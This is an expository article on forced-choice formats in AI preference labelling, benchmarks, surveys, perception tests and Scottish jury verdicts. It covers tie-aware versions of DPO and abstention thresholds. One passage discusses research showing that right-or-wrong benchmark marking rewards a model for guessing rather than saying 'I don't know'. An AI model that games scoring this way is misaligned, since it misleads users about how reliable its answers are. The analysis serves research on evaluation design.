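# Forced-Choice Formats in AI Training and Oversight, and What They Do to Uncertainty

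## What a forced choice is and how it can hide uncertainty

A forced choice is a question format in which the respondent must pick exactly one of the listed answers, none of which expresses uncertainty. "Which of these two replies is better, A or B?" is a forced choice, but it would not be if it also offered "about the same" or "can't tell". Pollsters and perception researchers used the format long before AI developers did. Developers now use it at nearly every stage of their work, with people or other AI models as the respondents, because single answers are easy to count and train on. The format can hide uncertainty because a respondent who is sure and one who is guessing can give the same answer. How much this matters depends on how the answers are used.

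### From the first label to the final test

In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by commercial chatbots, and asks which is better. Neither is obviously better. A developer who wants a model to write better poems shows pairs like this to paid labellers, and each labeller clicks on one.

Preference training uses the clicks to adjust a language model so that it produces more of what people picked. One method first trains a reward model, a second model that learns from judgements of quality to score any output. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred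 and rejected answers. Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

More forced choices follow. A second AI model may grade new poems as good or bad, which saves the cost of human graders. A safety classifier may have to label each poem safe or unsafe before the user sees it. When the developer tests the finished model by asking how long goldfish remember things, the model earns a mark for the right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

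Whether labellers can call a tie is a design decision. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. An even number of points has no middle, so the labeller has to lean one way. The strength of that lean also tends to be lost. Lambert notes that developers still reduced these graded answers to a binary signal for the reward model, so a labeller who barely preferred poem A and one who loved it contribute the same label.

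### Five states behind one answer

Someone who clicks on poem A may clearly prefer it, or may be in one of five other states. For each of those states, there is a response format that would reveal it.

| State | With the goldfish poems | Format that could express it |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equal | The labeller likes both poems exactly as much | Tie: "about the same" |
| The respondent lacks knowledge | The question is which poem has the more regular metre, and the labeller cannot scan verse | Abstention: "I don't know" |
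| The question is ambiguous | "Better" could mean funnier or better rhymed, and the answer changes with the meaning | Response set: mark every answer that is reasonable |
| Respondents disagree | Some labellers want rhyme, others dislike it, and all are sure | Several raters per item, with every answer kept |
| No option is right | The user asked for a goldfish and both poems are about a cat | "None of the above" |

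The response set is the least familiar of these formats. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as all the options a rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question then has three possible replies (yes, no, or both), while a forced choice allows only the first two. The paper uses response sets for indeterminacy, which occurs when more than one answer is reasonable even for a careful and informed respondent. Adding "Maybe" to a forced choice provides the third reply, as long as the instructions tell raters to use it exactly when both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, "Maybe" could stand for almost any row of the table.

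Keeping the rows separate is useful because they need different fixes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives two cases that look alike. In "Berlin decided ...", annotators may label Berlin as a place or an organisation, and a line in the guidelines would settle it. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and no guideline can supply that. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the same distinction between ambiguity, where the instructions are inadequate, and impossibility, where the item lacks the necessary information. They also describe managers who took low agreement as a sign of carelessness and refused to pay the annotators, which does nothing to clarify an ambiguous task. Some disagreement needs no fix. In the preference data behind *Diverging Preferences* (2024), labellers disagreed about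 formatting, personal taste and whether the chatbot should have refused.

Conflict is a common state that fits none of the rows neatly. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish it from indifference. Someone who must say whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent. Someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers is in conflict, and a "tie" button would badly misdescribe that. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews in which people decided who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18. These signs include hedging and back-and-forth reasoning, though, which people also show before reaching a firm decision.

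A single pick can hide the fact that a person finds more than one answer acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept one, several or none of three chatbot answers. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia. Three participants judged each prompt, and on 85 of 107 prompts (79%), more than one answer was accepted by at least two of them. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The result therefore mostly reflects how readily people accept answers. People can also accept two answers and still prefer one.

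Language models also use neutral options when they are offered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models reply "equal" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were one of these two. The drawback of offering such options is that a model that replies "depends" to everything gives the researcher very little information.

### The case for forcing an answer

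Suppose 100 people compare the two poems, with no tie allowed, and 52 pick A while 48 pick B. None of them expressed any doubt, but it still shows in the split. A developer who keeps the count knows that opinion is close to even, and a model trained on those labels can learn the same.

Whether it does learn this depends on how training scores the model's predictions. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the respondent reports their true belief. The simplest example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. If a share p of people pick poem A and the model states a probability q, its expected Brier score is

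p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The probability the model states doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.52, stating 0.52 gives an expected score of about 0.25, and stating certainty in A gives 0.48. Cross-entropy, the logarithmic score that developers use to train most language models and reward models, is also proper. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points to the formal result that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration, and to evidence that language models are roughly calibrated after their initial training on text.

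Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that gives 70% confidence on ten questions and gets seven right is calibrated on them. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If it had given 100% every time, its score would have been 0.30. A second model gives 100% on five of the questions and gets all five right, and gives 40% on the other five and gets two right. It is also calibrated, but it scores 0.12 because its confidence separates the easy questions from the hard ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

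The defence does not even need 100 votes on the same pair. A hundred different pairs of equally good poems, with one label each, will also split about evenly, and a model that picks up what the pairs have in common will learn a probability near one half. Flanigan and Si tested something close to this in simulation. A learner had to work out from forced answers how much weight a simulated person gives to each of five features of a candidate. When undecided people flipped a fair coin, the learned weights were off, but in no particular direction, and decisions based on them lost only 0.5% of the available value on average. (On the worst possible case they lost 21%.)

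*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) mathematically analyzes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and finds that people's preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, if a doctor treats a patient at a 30% risk of illness but not at 20%, we learn how she weighs missed illness against needless treatment, but we learn almost nothing about this from her decisions in obvious cases.

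This defence still seems to have two weaknesses. The split between answers doesn't show what caused it, and it is slow to collect. A hundred people choosing at random and a hundred people with firm, opposed tastes can both produce 52 to 48. The difference is irrelevant for predicting the next click, but it matters a good deal for deciding what to write. If people are choosing at random, either poem will do, but if their tastes are firm, about half the readers will be unhappy with either one. Flanigan and Si also tested learners that could use an "undecided" answer, and these usually learned faster. At a middling level of indecision, the error in the learned weights after 100 questions was 0.014, against 0.16 for forced answers under ideal conditions (the maximum is 2). Forced answers did better only when indecision was extreme. However, the people were simulated and reported their indecision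 much as the learner expected, which real people may not do.

### Where the defence breaks down

If a pair of poems has a single label, "A", a model fits that label best by giving A a probability of 1. Similar pairs with the opposite label would pull the estimate back towards one half, but an unusual request may have no similar pairs, and a large model can memorise the pairs it has seen. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and related methods for treating each label as certain, although human judgements vary with time and context, and argues that the trained model can drift from what people wanted. The dispute is about generalisation, because one label per item is enough if the model groups the right items together.

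Biased tie-breaking is harder to fix, because more data does not help. Suppose 20 people prefer poem A, 20 prefer poem B and 60 cannot tell them apart. If the 60 flip coins, the expected result is 50 to 50. If 45 of them click on A because it is longer, the result is 65 to 35, and a model trained with a proper scoring rule will learn to predict 65%, which is correct as a forecast of clicks. Guerdan and colleagues call such distortions forced-choice selection effects. To undo them, a researcher has to know how raters choose among the answers they find reasonable. The forced answers alone do not show this, because 65 firm supporters of A and 35 of B would have produced the same data. In the simulations by Flanigan and Si, undecided people who favoured candidates resembling themselves shifted the learned weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs. The average loss was only 2.6%, but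 the worst-case loss reached 39%.

Uncertainty can also be preserved throughout training and then lost at the last step, when the model's probability is converted into a choice. Poem A is selected whether the model gives it a 52% or a 99% probability. Guerdan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an item counts as positive once its probability reaches a cutoff. For Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the cutoff for "toxic" is 0.5.

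Chua and colleagues show how much naming one winner per prompt can distort a summary. Answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, yet a majority of raters had accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. With only three raters, ties are frequent, and software that gives every tie to the first answer listed would give A about as large a lead in wins even if raters accepted answers at random.

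### When answering pays better than abstaining

Once a respondent may abstain, they need a rule for when to do it. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A respondent whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

from answering. This beats the zero for abstaining when p > L/(1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering pays better.

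| Penalty L | Threshold | Expected score for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |

Someone who is 60% sure should therefore answer under the two milder penalties and abstain under the harshest. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking, which many AI benchmarks use, sets L = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

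The same incentive can be written as different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues note that deducting 3 points for an error is strategically equivalent to deducting nothing and awarding 0.75 for an abstention. (Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, where τ is the threshold, so at τ = 0.85 the gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.85. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the decision.

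All of this assumes that the respondent knows p. A model that believes it is right 80% of the time, but is right only half the time, will answer under L = 3 and lose one point per question on average. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold and calls it a description of idealised behaviour, because training may not produce a model that follows the rule, and the model's confidence may not match its real chance of being right.

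Models also abstain at some level of confidence when nobody has set a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was 38.6%. By the formula, this corresponds to a penalty of about 0.63, as if a wrong answer lost fewer points than a right one gained.

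## What surveys, perception tests and juries learned from adding a "not sure" answer

People also have to decide how unsure they must be before they abstain, and survey researchers have long disagreed about what a "don't know" answer means. Suppose a pollster asks whether the government should keep the estate tax, a US tax on large fortunes left at death. Some people say "don't know" because they have no view. Others have a view, or could form one in half a minute, but say "don't know" because it is quicker.

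### Invented opinions or skipped work

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people with no opinion on an issue will invent one when asked, and answer more or less at random. On this view, a no-opinion option keeps those random answers out of the data. The opposing view is that the option encourages satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer instead of working to find the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys in 1991.

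Both views predict that more people will say "don't know" when a survey offers that option, especially people who know little about the subject. They differ on whether the answers that disappear were invented or real. If they were invented, the remaining answers should be of better quality. If people chose "don't know" only to save effort, quality should stay the same, and the pollster has lost real opinions.

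In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues reported nine experiments in three household surveys, in which only some respondents were offered a no-opinion option. The researchers measured quality by checking whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, and whether answers shifted when the question changed in a way that should matter to someone with a real opinion. A person answering at random would do badly on both. Leaving the option out did not make the answers worse on either measure.

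People with the least education and people who put little effort into the interview were more likely to choose "not sure". The option was also more popular when people answered in secret instead of aloud, and on questions late in the survey. The education result fits both satisficing and a real lack of opinion, since less educated people may have fewer opinions. The effect of late questions is better evidence for satisficing, because people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions. Secrecy is harder to interpret, because it may make laziness easier but also removes the embarrassment of admitting to having no view.

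Many polling organisations took the advice and stopped offering "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested whether the advice still holds for online panels. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions. People without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times (15%), ranging from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax. One respondent answered "don't know" about the estate tax, later got the same question without that option, and wrote in to call the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

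Much of this agrees with the 2002 study. People who knew least about politics chose the "not sure" option about twice as often as those who knew most (22.5% against 10.7%). Among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition shifted by an average of 1 percentage point, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

The exception is people who knew little about politics, mostly on issues that get little attention. Without a "don't know" option, they split almost evenly on keeping the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, and about 56% of the group chose "don't know". If they had all guessed at random without that option, this would explain about 6 points of the 10-point difference. The rest could be sampling error, or guesses that leaned one way. Adding the option shifted this group's answers by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points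 on an infrastructure bill, enough to reverse whether the least or the best informed people seemed more supportive. The best-informed people barely moved on these questions. Three of the eight policies did not follow the pattern.

So both views may be right, about different people. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" if given the option answered at random, and that the others had a preference. The random share was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. To get these figures, they assume that people who say "don't know" to save effort have the same mix of opinions as people who answer. The figures are also less precise than they look. If 68% of people with an opinion support a policy, random answers from 37% of the 15% who would have said "don't know" would lower measured support by about 1 point (0.15 × 0.37 × 18), which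 is the same small shift that could be due to chance.

The two studies also measured different things. Elkjær and Wlezien measured the balance of opinion and how sure people felt. People offered "don't know" were surer of the answers they did give, by 0.2 standard deviations, as expected if unsure people leave the sample. This doesn't show that the remaining answers would be more stable a month later, which is closer to what the 2002 study tested. Elkjær and Wlezien advise leaving the option out on prominent issues, where it mostly shrinks the sample, and considering it on obscure ones.

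A third motive for answering "don't know" is to hide a socially unacceptable opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky (2004), who found that some people do this when asked about subjects such as racial integration.

### Which picture has more dots?

Perception researchers, unlike pollsters, can choose tasks with known right answers. Gustav Fechner, who pioneered such tests in the nineteenth century, let people say they were undecided and split those answers equally between the two options. About a century later, researchers largely dropped the undecided option under the influence of signal detection theory, which separates how well people perceive a difference from how willing they are to report it. Two people who see equally well may say "not sure" at very different rates because one is more cautious, and forcing both to choose keeps that caution out of the data.

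Forced comparisons also have an advantage over rating scales. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may understand a label such as "good" differently, whereas picking the better of two images doesn't depend on the label. The answers also yield a unit called the just noticeable difference, at which half of people can see which image is better. The other half guess, and half of their guesses are right, so 75% of answers are correct.

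Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding a "not sure" answer in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*. They showed online workers two images of scattered dots for five seconds and asked which had more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each worker judged 40 pairs with only "left" and "right" as answers and 40 pairs with "not sure" as a third option. The two formats came in random order, and workers then rated the workload of each. Of 254 workers, 235 passed checks for careless answering.

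The researchers fitted a curve to each set of answers, giving the chance of a correct answer when one image has x extra dots:

ψ(x) = ½ + ½Φ((x − μ)/σ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and σ sets how gradually it rises. The first ½ is there because guessing is right half the time. When x = μ, Φ is ½ and the whole expression is 0.75, so μ is the just noticeable difference. Like Fechner, the researchers counted each "not sure" as half right and half wrong.

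| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (median, 0 to 100) | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Mental demand (median, 0 to 100) | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Misfit of the curve (lower is better) | 37.0 | 23.3 |
| Rank correlation with the true number of dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Just noticeable difference | 25.2 dots | 27.1 dots |

Jenadeleh and colleagues conclude that a "not sure" answer lowered mental load and improved the model, but the evidence on load is thin. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and only one of the six sub-scales, mental demand, showed a significant difference. Six independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

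The better fit is more interesting, because the forced-choice answers departed from the curve by more than chance would likely produce (p = 0.008) and the other set did not (p = 0.27). But the paper's effect sizes for the gains in fit and correlation (0.98 and 0.79) seem to compare each gain with how much it varied when the researchers randomly redrew their sample of workers. If so, each gain is at most about one standard error, which is weak evidence. The shift in the just noticeable difference is clearer, with an effect size of 2.29. Forced choice also gave a slightly more precise estimate of that threshold.

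Workers chose "not sure" on 10% of pairs overall, with the rate rising from 6% when the images differed by 40 dots to 14% when they differed by two. With a two-dot difference, only 55% of forced answers were correct. By the reasoning behind the 75% point, about nine in ten workers could not see that difference, yet most of them still picked a side when they could have said "not sure". Some of them may have felt sure, since a random pattern of 300 dots can easily look fuller than one of 302.

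People who said "not sure" often seem to have had some idea of the right answer. Forced choice produced 603 more correct answers and 328 more wrong ones than the format that allowed "not sure", a total of 931, which is also the number of "not sure" answers. If nothing else changed between the formats, people who would have said "not sure" were right about 65% of the time when they had to guess. Counting "not sure" answers as coin flips therefore understates what people could see, which would help explain why the threshold rose by two dots. Jenadeleh and colleagues leave open which threshold is more accurate. The actual number of dots can't settle this, because the threshold describes the observers.

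### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish juries could once return a verdict of guilty, not guilty or not proven. The last two had the same legal effect, and the courts discouraged judges from explaining the difference. The term "not proven" dates from the seventeenth century, when juries decided whether particular facts were proven and left the overall verdict to the judge.

In a two-verdict system, a juror with a reasonable doubt about guilt should already choose "not guilty", because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. "Not proven" resembles a "not sure" option but is also an acquittal, so adding it should leave the number of convictions unchanged.

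In experiments, jurors convicted less often when they had a third verdict to choose from. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) combined 10 mock trials in which 1,778 jurors gave individual verdicts. The share of jurors who convicted was 39.2% with two verdicts and 28.7% with three. After allowing for differences between the trials, the odds of conviction were about 41% lower with three verdicts (95% confidence interval 24% to 54%). Only three trials showed a clear effect by themselves, and the result of the one civil case, about a city council sued over a death, tended in the opposite direction.

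Almost half of those jurors come from one experiment, the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019). In it, 863 people watched an hour-long video of a fictional rape or assault trial, gave their own view and then deliberated in 64 juries. Half the juries had "not proven" available. Before deliberation, jurors favoured these verdicts:

| Verdicts available | Guilty | Not guilty | Not proven |
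|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38% | 62% | (not offered) |
| Three | 28% | 23% | 50% |

The researchers varied the available verdicts but not the evidence, so the table shows roughly how the "not proven" jurors would otherwise have voted. When "not proven" was an option, support for "not guilty" was 39 points lower and support for "guilty" was 10 points lower, so about four in five of those jurors would have acquitted and one in five would have convicted.

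The juries' final verdicts showed no such effect. Three of the 32 two-verdict juries convicted, as did four of the 32 three-verdict juries, though with so few juries only a very large difference would have been detectable. When three-verdict juries acquitted, they chose "not proven" in 24 of 26 cases. Real juries and judges used it much less, in 17% of all acquittals in Scotland in 2017–18 and 35% of acquittals for rape and attempted rape. The researchers had deliberately made the evidence in both videos finely balanced, which probably explains much of the gap. This fits an earlier experiment in which Hope and colleagues (2008) varied the strength of the prosecution's case. The number of available verdicts was associated with jurors' decisions only when the evidence was moderate.

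The Scottish Government study found that jurors gave different reasons for the two acquittals. Those who chose "not guilty" tended to believe that the accused was innocent or that a witness was not telling the truth, while those who chose "not proven" tended to think that the evidence fell short or were unable to decide between competing accounts. Many took "not proven" to mean "probably guilty, but not proven to the necessary standard". A fairly common mistake was to believe that it allowed a retrial. Juries rarely discussed its meaning at any length, even when they returned it as their verdict, so jurors who agreed on "not proven" did not necessarily agree on what it meant or why they chose it.

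These reasons suggest why a second acquittal verdict could reduce convictions. A juror who thinks the accused probably did it may be reluctant to say "not guilty", which sounds like a finding of innocence, and may convict if that is the only alternative. With "not proven", this juror can acquit without seeming to declare the accused innocent. Jackson and colleagues also consider that jurors may use the verdict as an easy compromise between the other two, much as satisficing would predict.

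One experiment helps separate these explanations. Curley and colleagues (2022), whose results Jackson and colleagues describe, gave some mock jurors only two verdicts, "proven" and "not proven". These jurors convicted less often than those choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty", and about as often as those with all three Scottish verdicts. They had no middle option to use as a compromise, so in that trial the wording alone was enough to lower convictions.

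A mock trial can't show how many of the lost convictions would have been correct, so it can't show whether fewer convictions is a good result. Supporters of "not proven" saw it as protection against wrongful conviction. Opponents, including the charity Rape Crisis Scotland, argued that it distressed people who had reported sexual assault and added to acquittals in those cases. In the mock rape trial, however, it had no statistically significant effect on jurors' verdicts.

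Scotland abolished the "not proven" verdict for all new criminal trials from 1 January 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance said the verdict was widely misunderstood and could leave a lingering stigma on the accused. On the same date, the majority needed to convict rose from 8 of 15 jurors to 10. The experiments suggest that removing "not proven" will make individual jurors more willing to convict, but the larger majority makes conviction harder. The national conviction rate alone will therefore not show the effect of removing the verdict.

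## Preference labels without a tie option

Many labellers who compare AI answers cannot mark a tie, so they must pick one even when the answers seem equally good. What a model learns from these forced picks depends on the formula that turns them into scores and on whether the developer keeps or discards the near-ties.

### A winner between two equal answers

One question in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset for preference training, is what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Two of the answers correctly describe her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored the dataset, gave both 8.5. In a version of the dataset that developers commonly train on, one is still labelled the winner. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, present the pair as an example of a tie, with differences only in order and format, one of which is that the winner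 ends with the line "Confidence: 95%". Training on this pair pushes a model slightly towards adding such lines, which GPT-4's equal scores don't justify.

Tied pairs are common. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs and in 12.1% of the pairs in its training version. Ties also made up 29.4% of the votes they examined from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

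*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The labeller picked the first, but ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two answers almost identically, with an average gap of 0.003.

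Most preference training handles such picks with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal answers (d = 0) each win half the time. At a gap of 2, A wins 88% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* points out that real comparisons may not follow such a simple scoring model, but the formula needs only a list of winners and losers, which a forced choice provides.

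If labellers chose at random between equally good answers, their labels over many such pairs would lead the formula to a gap of zero, but most pairs have only one label. On each pair, DPO raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the gap the model currently gives the pair. This factor is one half when the model already treats the answers as equal, and it never reaches zero. The label on the de Valois pair therefore changes the model even if the model's scores are already right. Opposite labels on similar pairs can cancel these changes, unless labellers share a bias such as favouring longer answers.

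Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way labels show only the average direction of preference on a question, and cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from hidden ties. Asking the same labellers again shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting them abstain shows what share have no preference between the two options.

### Two formulas with room for a tie

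Statisticians addressed this problem decades before language models. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" because their perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference. In their model, a judge senses the gap between two items with some random error and declares a tie when the sensed gap falls below a threshold. This gives

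P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^(−d)) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^d),

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. The threshold is the natural logarithm of ν. When ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. When ν = 2, equal answers win, lose and tie one third of the time each.

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to stay at e^d, as they are under Bradley-Terry, however many ties there are. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which leads to

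P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2δe^(−d/2)),

where δ sets how common ties are. At δ = ½, equal answers again win, lose and tie one third of the time each.

The two models agree at a gap of zero but differ noticeably at a gap of 2. The last two columns of this table give the gap a Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data if labellers had to settle every tie with a coin flip or if the developer discarded every tie.

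| True gap of 2 | A wins | Tie | B wins | Learned gap, coin flips | Learned gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88% | (none) | 12% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 1.83 | 2.52 |
| Davidson, δ = ½ | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.31 | 2.00 |

Coin flips make answers look closer in quality than they are. Liu and colleagues prove this for the Rao-Kupper model, where

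learned gap = d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The correction always shrinks the gap between two answers' scores, but it never changes which answer scores higher and never exceeds ln[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.22 for ν = 2. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias can still be substantial, because most gaps in real data are small. But with ν = 2, small gaps shrink by about 11%, and a developer could largely offset that by giving the scores slightly more weight when training the model. The bias becomes serious only if ties are very common. With ν = 5, small gaps shrink by 44%, but that value implies that labellers would call a tie on two thirds of pairs with equally good answers, and on 38% of pairs with a gap as large as 2.

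Discarding ties causes no bias if Davidson's model is right, but it exaggerates the gaps between responses if Rao and Kupper's is. The choice between the models therefore matters even to a developer who doesn't plan to train on ties.

### Throwing the near-ties away

Many developers discard near-ties. For the DPO stage of its Llama 3 models, Meta kept pairs in which labellers rated the chosen answer "significantly better or better" than the other and dropped pairs with similar answers. Alibaba's Qwen2 recipe avoids near-ties by having the model write several answers to each prompt and a reward model select the best and worst as a pair.

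There is good evidence for this practice, at least with ordinary DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested it on translation and summarisation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one counted as the winner. For summarisation, the researchers first trained a model with DPO on existing human preferences, then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as tied, which covered about 15% of pairs.

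Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse on both tasks. All of the best models came from training on clear pairs only.

But discarding ties has a less obvious drawback, which is that the model never sees examples of answers that deserve similar scores. Chen and colleagues checked this on new translations, using the Rao-Kupper formula with ν = 3 to classify each pair. With that setting, a tie is the most likely outcome when the gap between the two scores is below about 0.85.

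| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version of DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 13 between the model's implied scores for two answers means near-certainty that one is better. The model trained without ties often produced gaps this large for pairs that BLEURT scored almost identically, sometimes in favour of one answer and sometimes the other. This matters little to someone who only wants good translations, but more to someone who uses the implied scores to rank or filter other answers.

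The discarded labels also cost money to collect. Rao and Kupper had already complained that a model without ties wastes "the information contained in the no-preference class". Training on ties can also make a model rely less on irrelevant features, according to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*.

### Training on the ties

Chen and colleagues instead kept the ties and replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. On a clear pair, both versions widen the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does. On a tied pair, they move the gap towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, and have no effect once it is zero. The researchers assumed that equally good answers tie half the time (ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper, δ = 1 for Davidson).

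With these versions, adding ties no longer hurt performance. The models performed about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs and stayed closer to the model they started from, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is a standard way to measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers usually prefer to keep it small, because a model that drifts far from its starting point may lose abilities that the preference data didn't cover.

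The theory of DPO suggests why ties hold a model in place. Let γ be the true probability that people prefer A to B, and let β be the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting point. Ideally, training multiplies the model's ratio of A's probability to B's by

(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β).

For a tie, γ is one half and the multiplier is 1, so the ratio, and with it the model's relative preference, should not change. If people instead prefer A 88% of the time and β is 0.5, the multiplier is about 55. Ties also have some of this effect in ordinary DPO, which stayed closer to the starting model when its data included them but produced worse results.

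The translation result is limited because BLEURT both decided which pairs were ties and graded the finished models. In the published version of the paper, Chen and colleagues (2025) report further gains over ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning, using more natural definitions of a tie. According to Chen's conference slides, two translations tied if different metrics ranked them differently. In mathematics, the model answered each question eight times, and if all eight answers were correct, two chosen at random formed a tie. A developer has little reason to teach a model to prefer one correct derivation to another. In the slides, Chen attributes the gain in mathematics to models keeping more of the answers they already got right.

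Liu and colleagues could not find enough human-labelled ties, so they asked two AI models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, a yes-or-no question about whether the paired answers in HH-RLHF were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama rated 847 as equally good (about 0.5%) and Qwen 3,553 (about 2%). Both rates are far below the 29.4% tie rate among Arena voters. The answers and labellers differed from Arena's, but the yes-or-no question is also itself a forced choice, and it seems to set a much stricter standard than a tie button.

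With so few ties, the researchers had to build training sets with a larger share of them. As that share grew, judges increasingly preferred the tie-aware model to one trained with DPO. When Llama labelled and Qwen judged, the tie-aware model won more than half of the decided comparisons once ties exceeded 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed. It won most clearly when the data contained only ties, but then ordinary DPO could learn only from picks between answers that an AI labeller considered equal.

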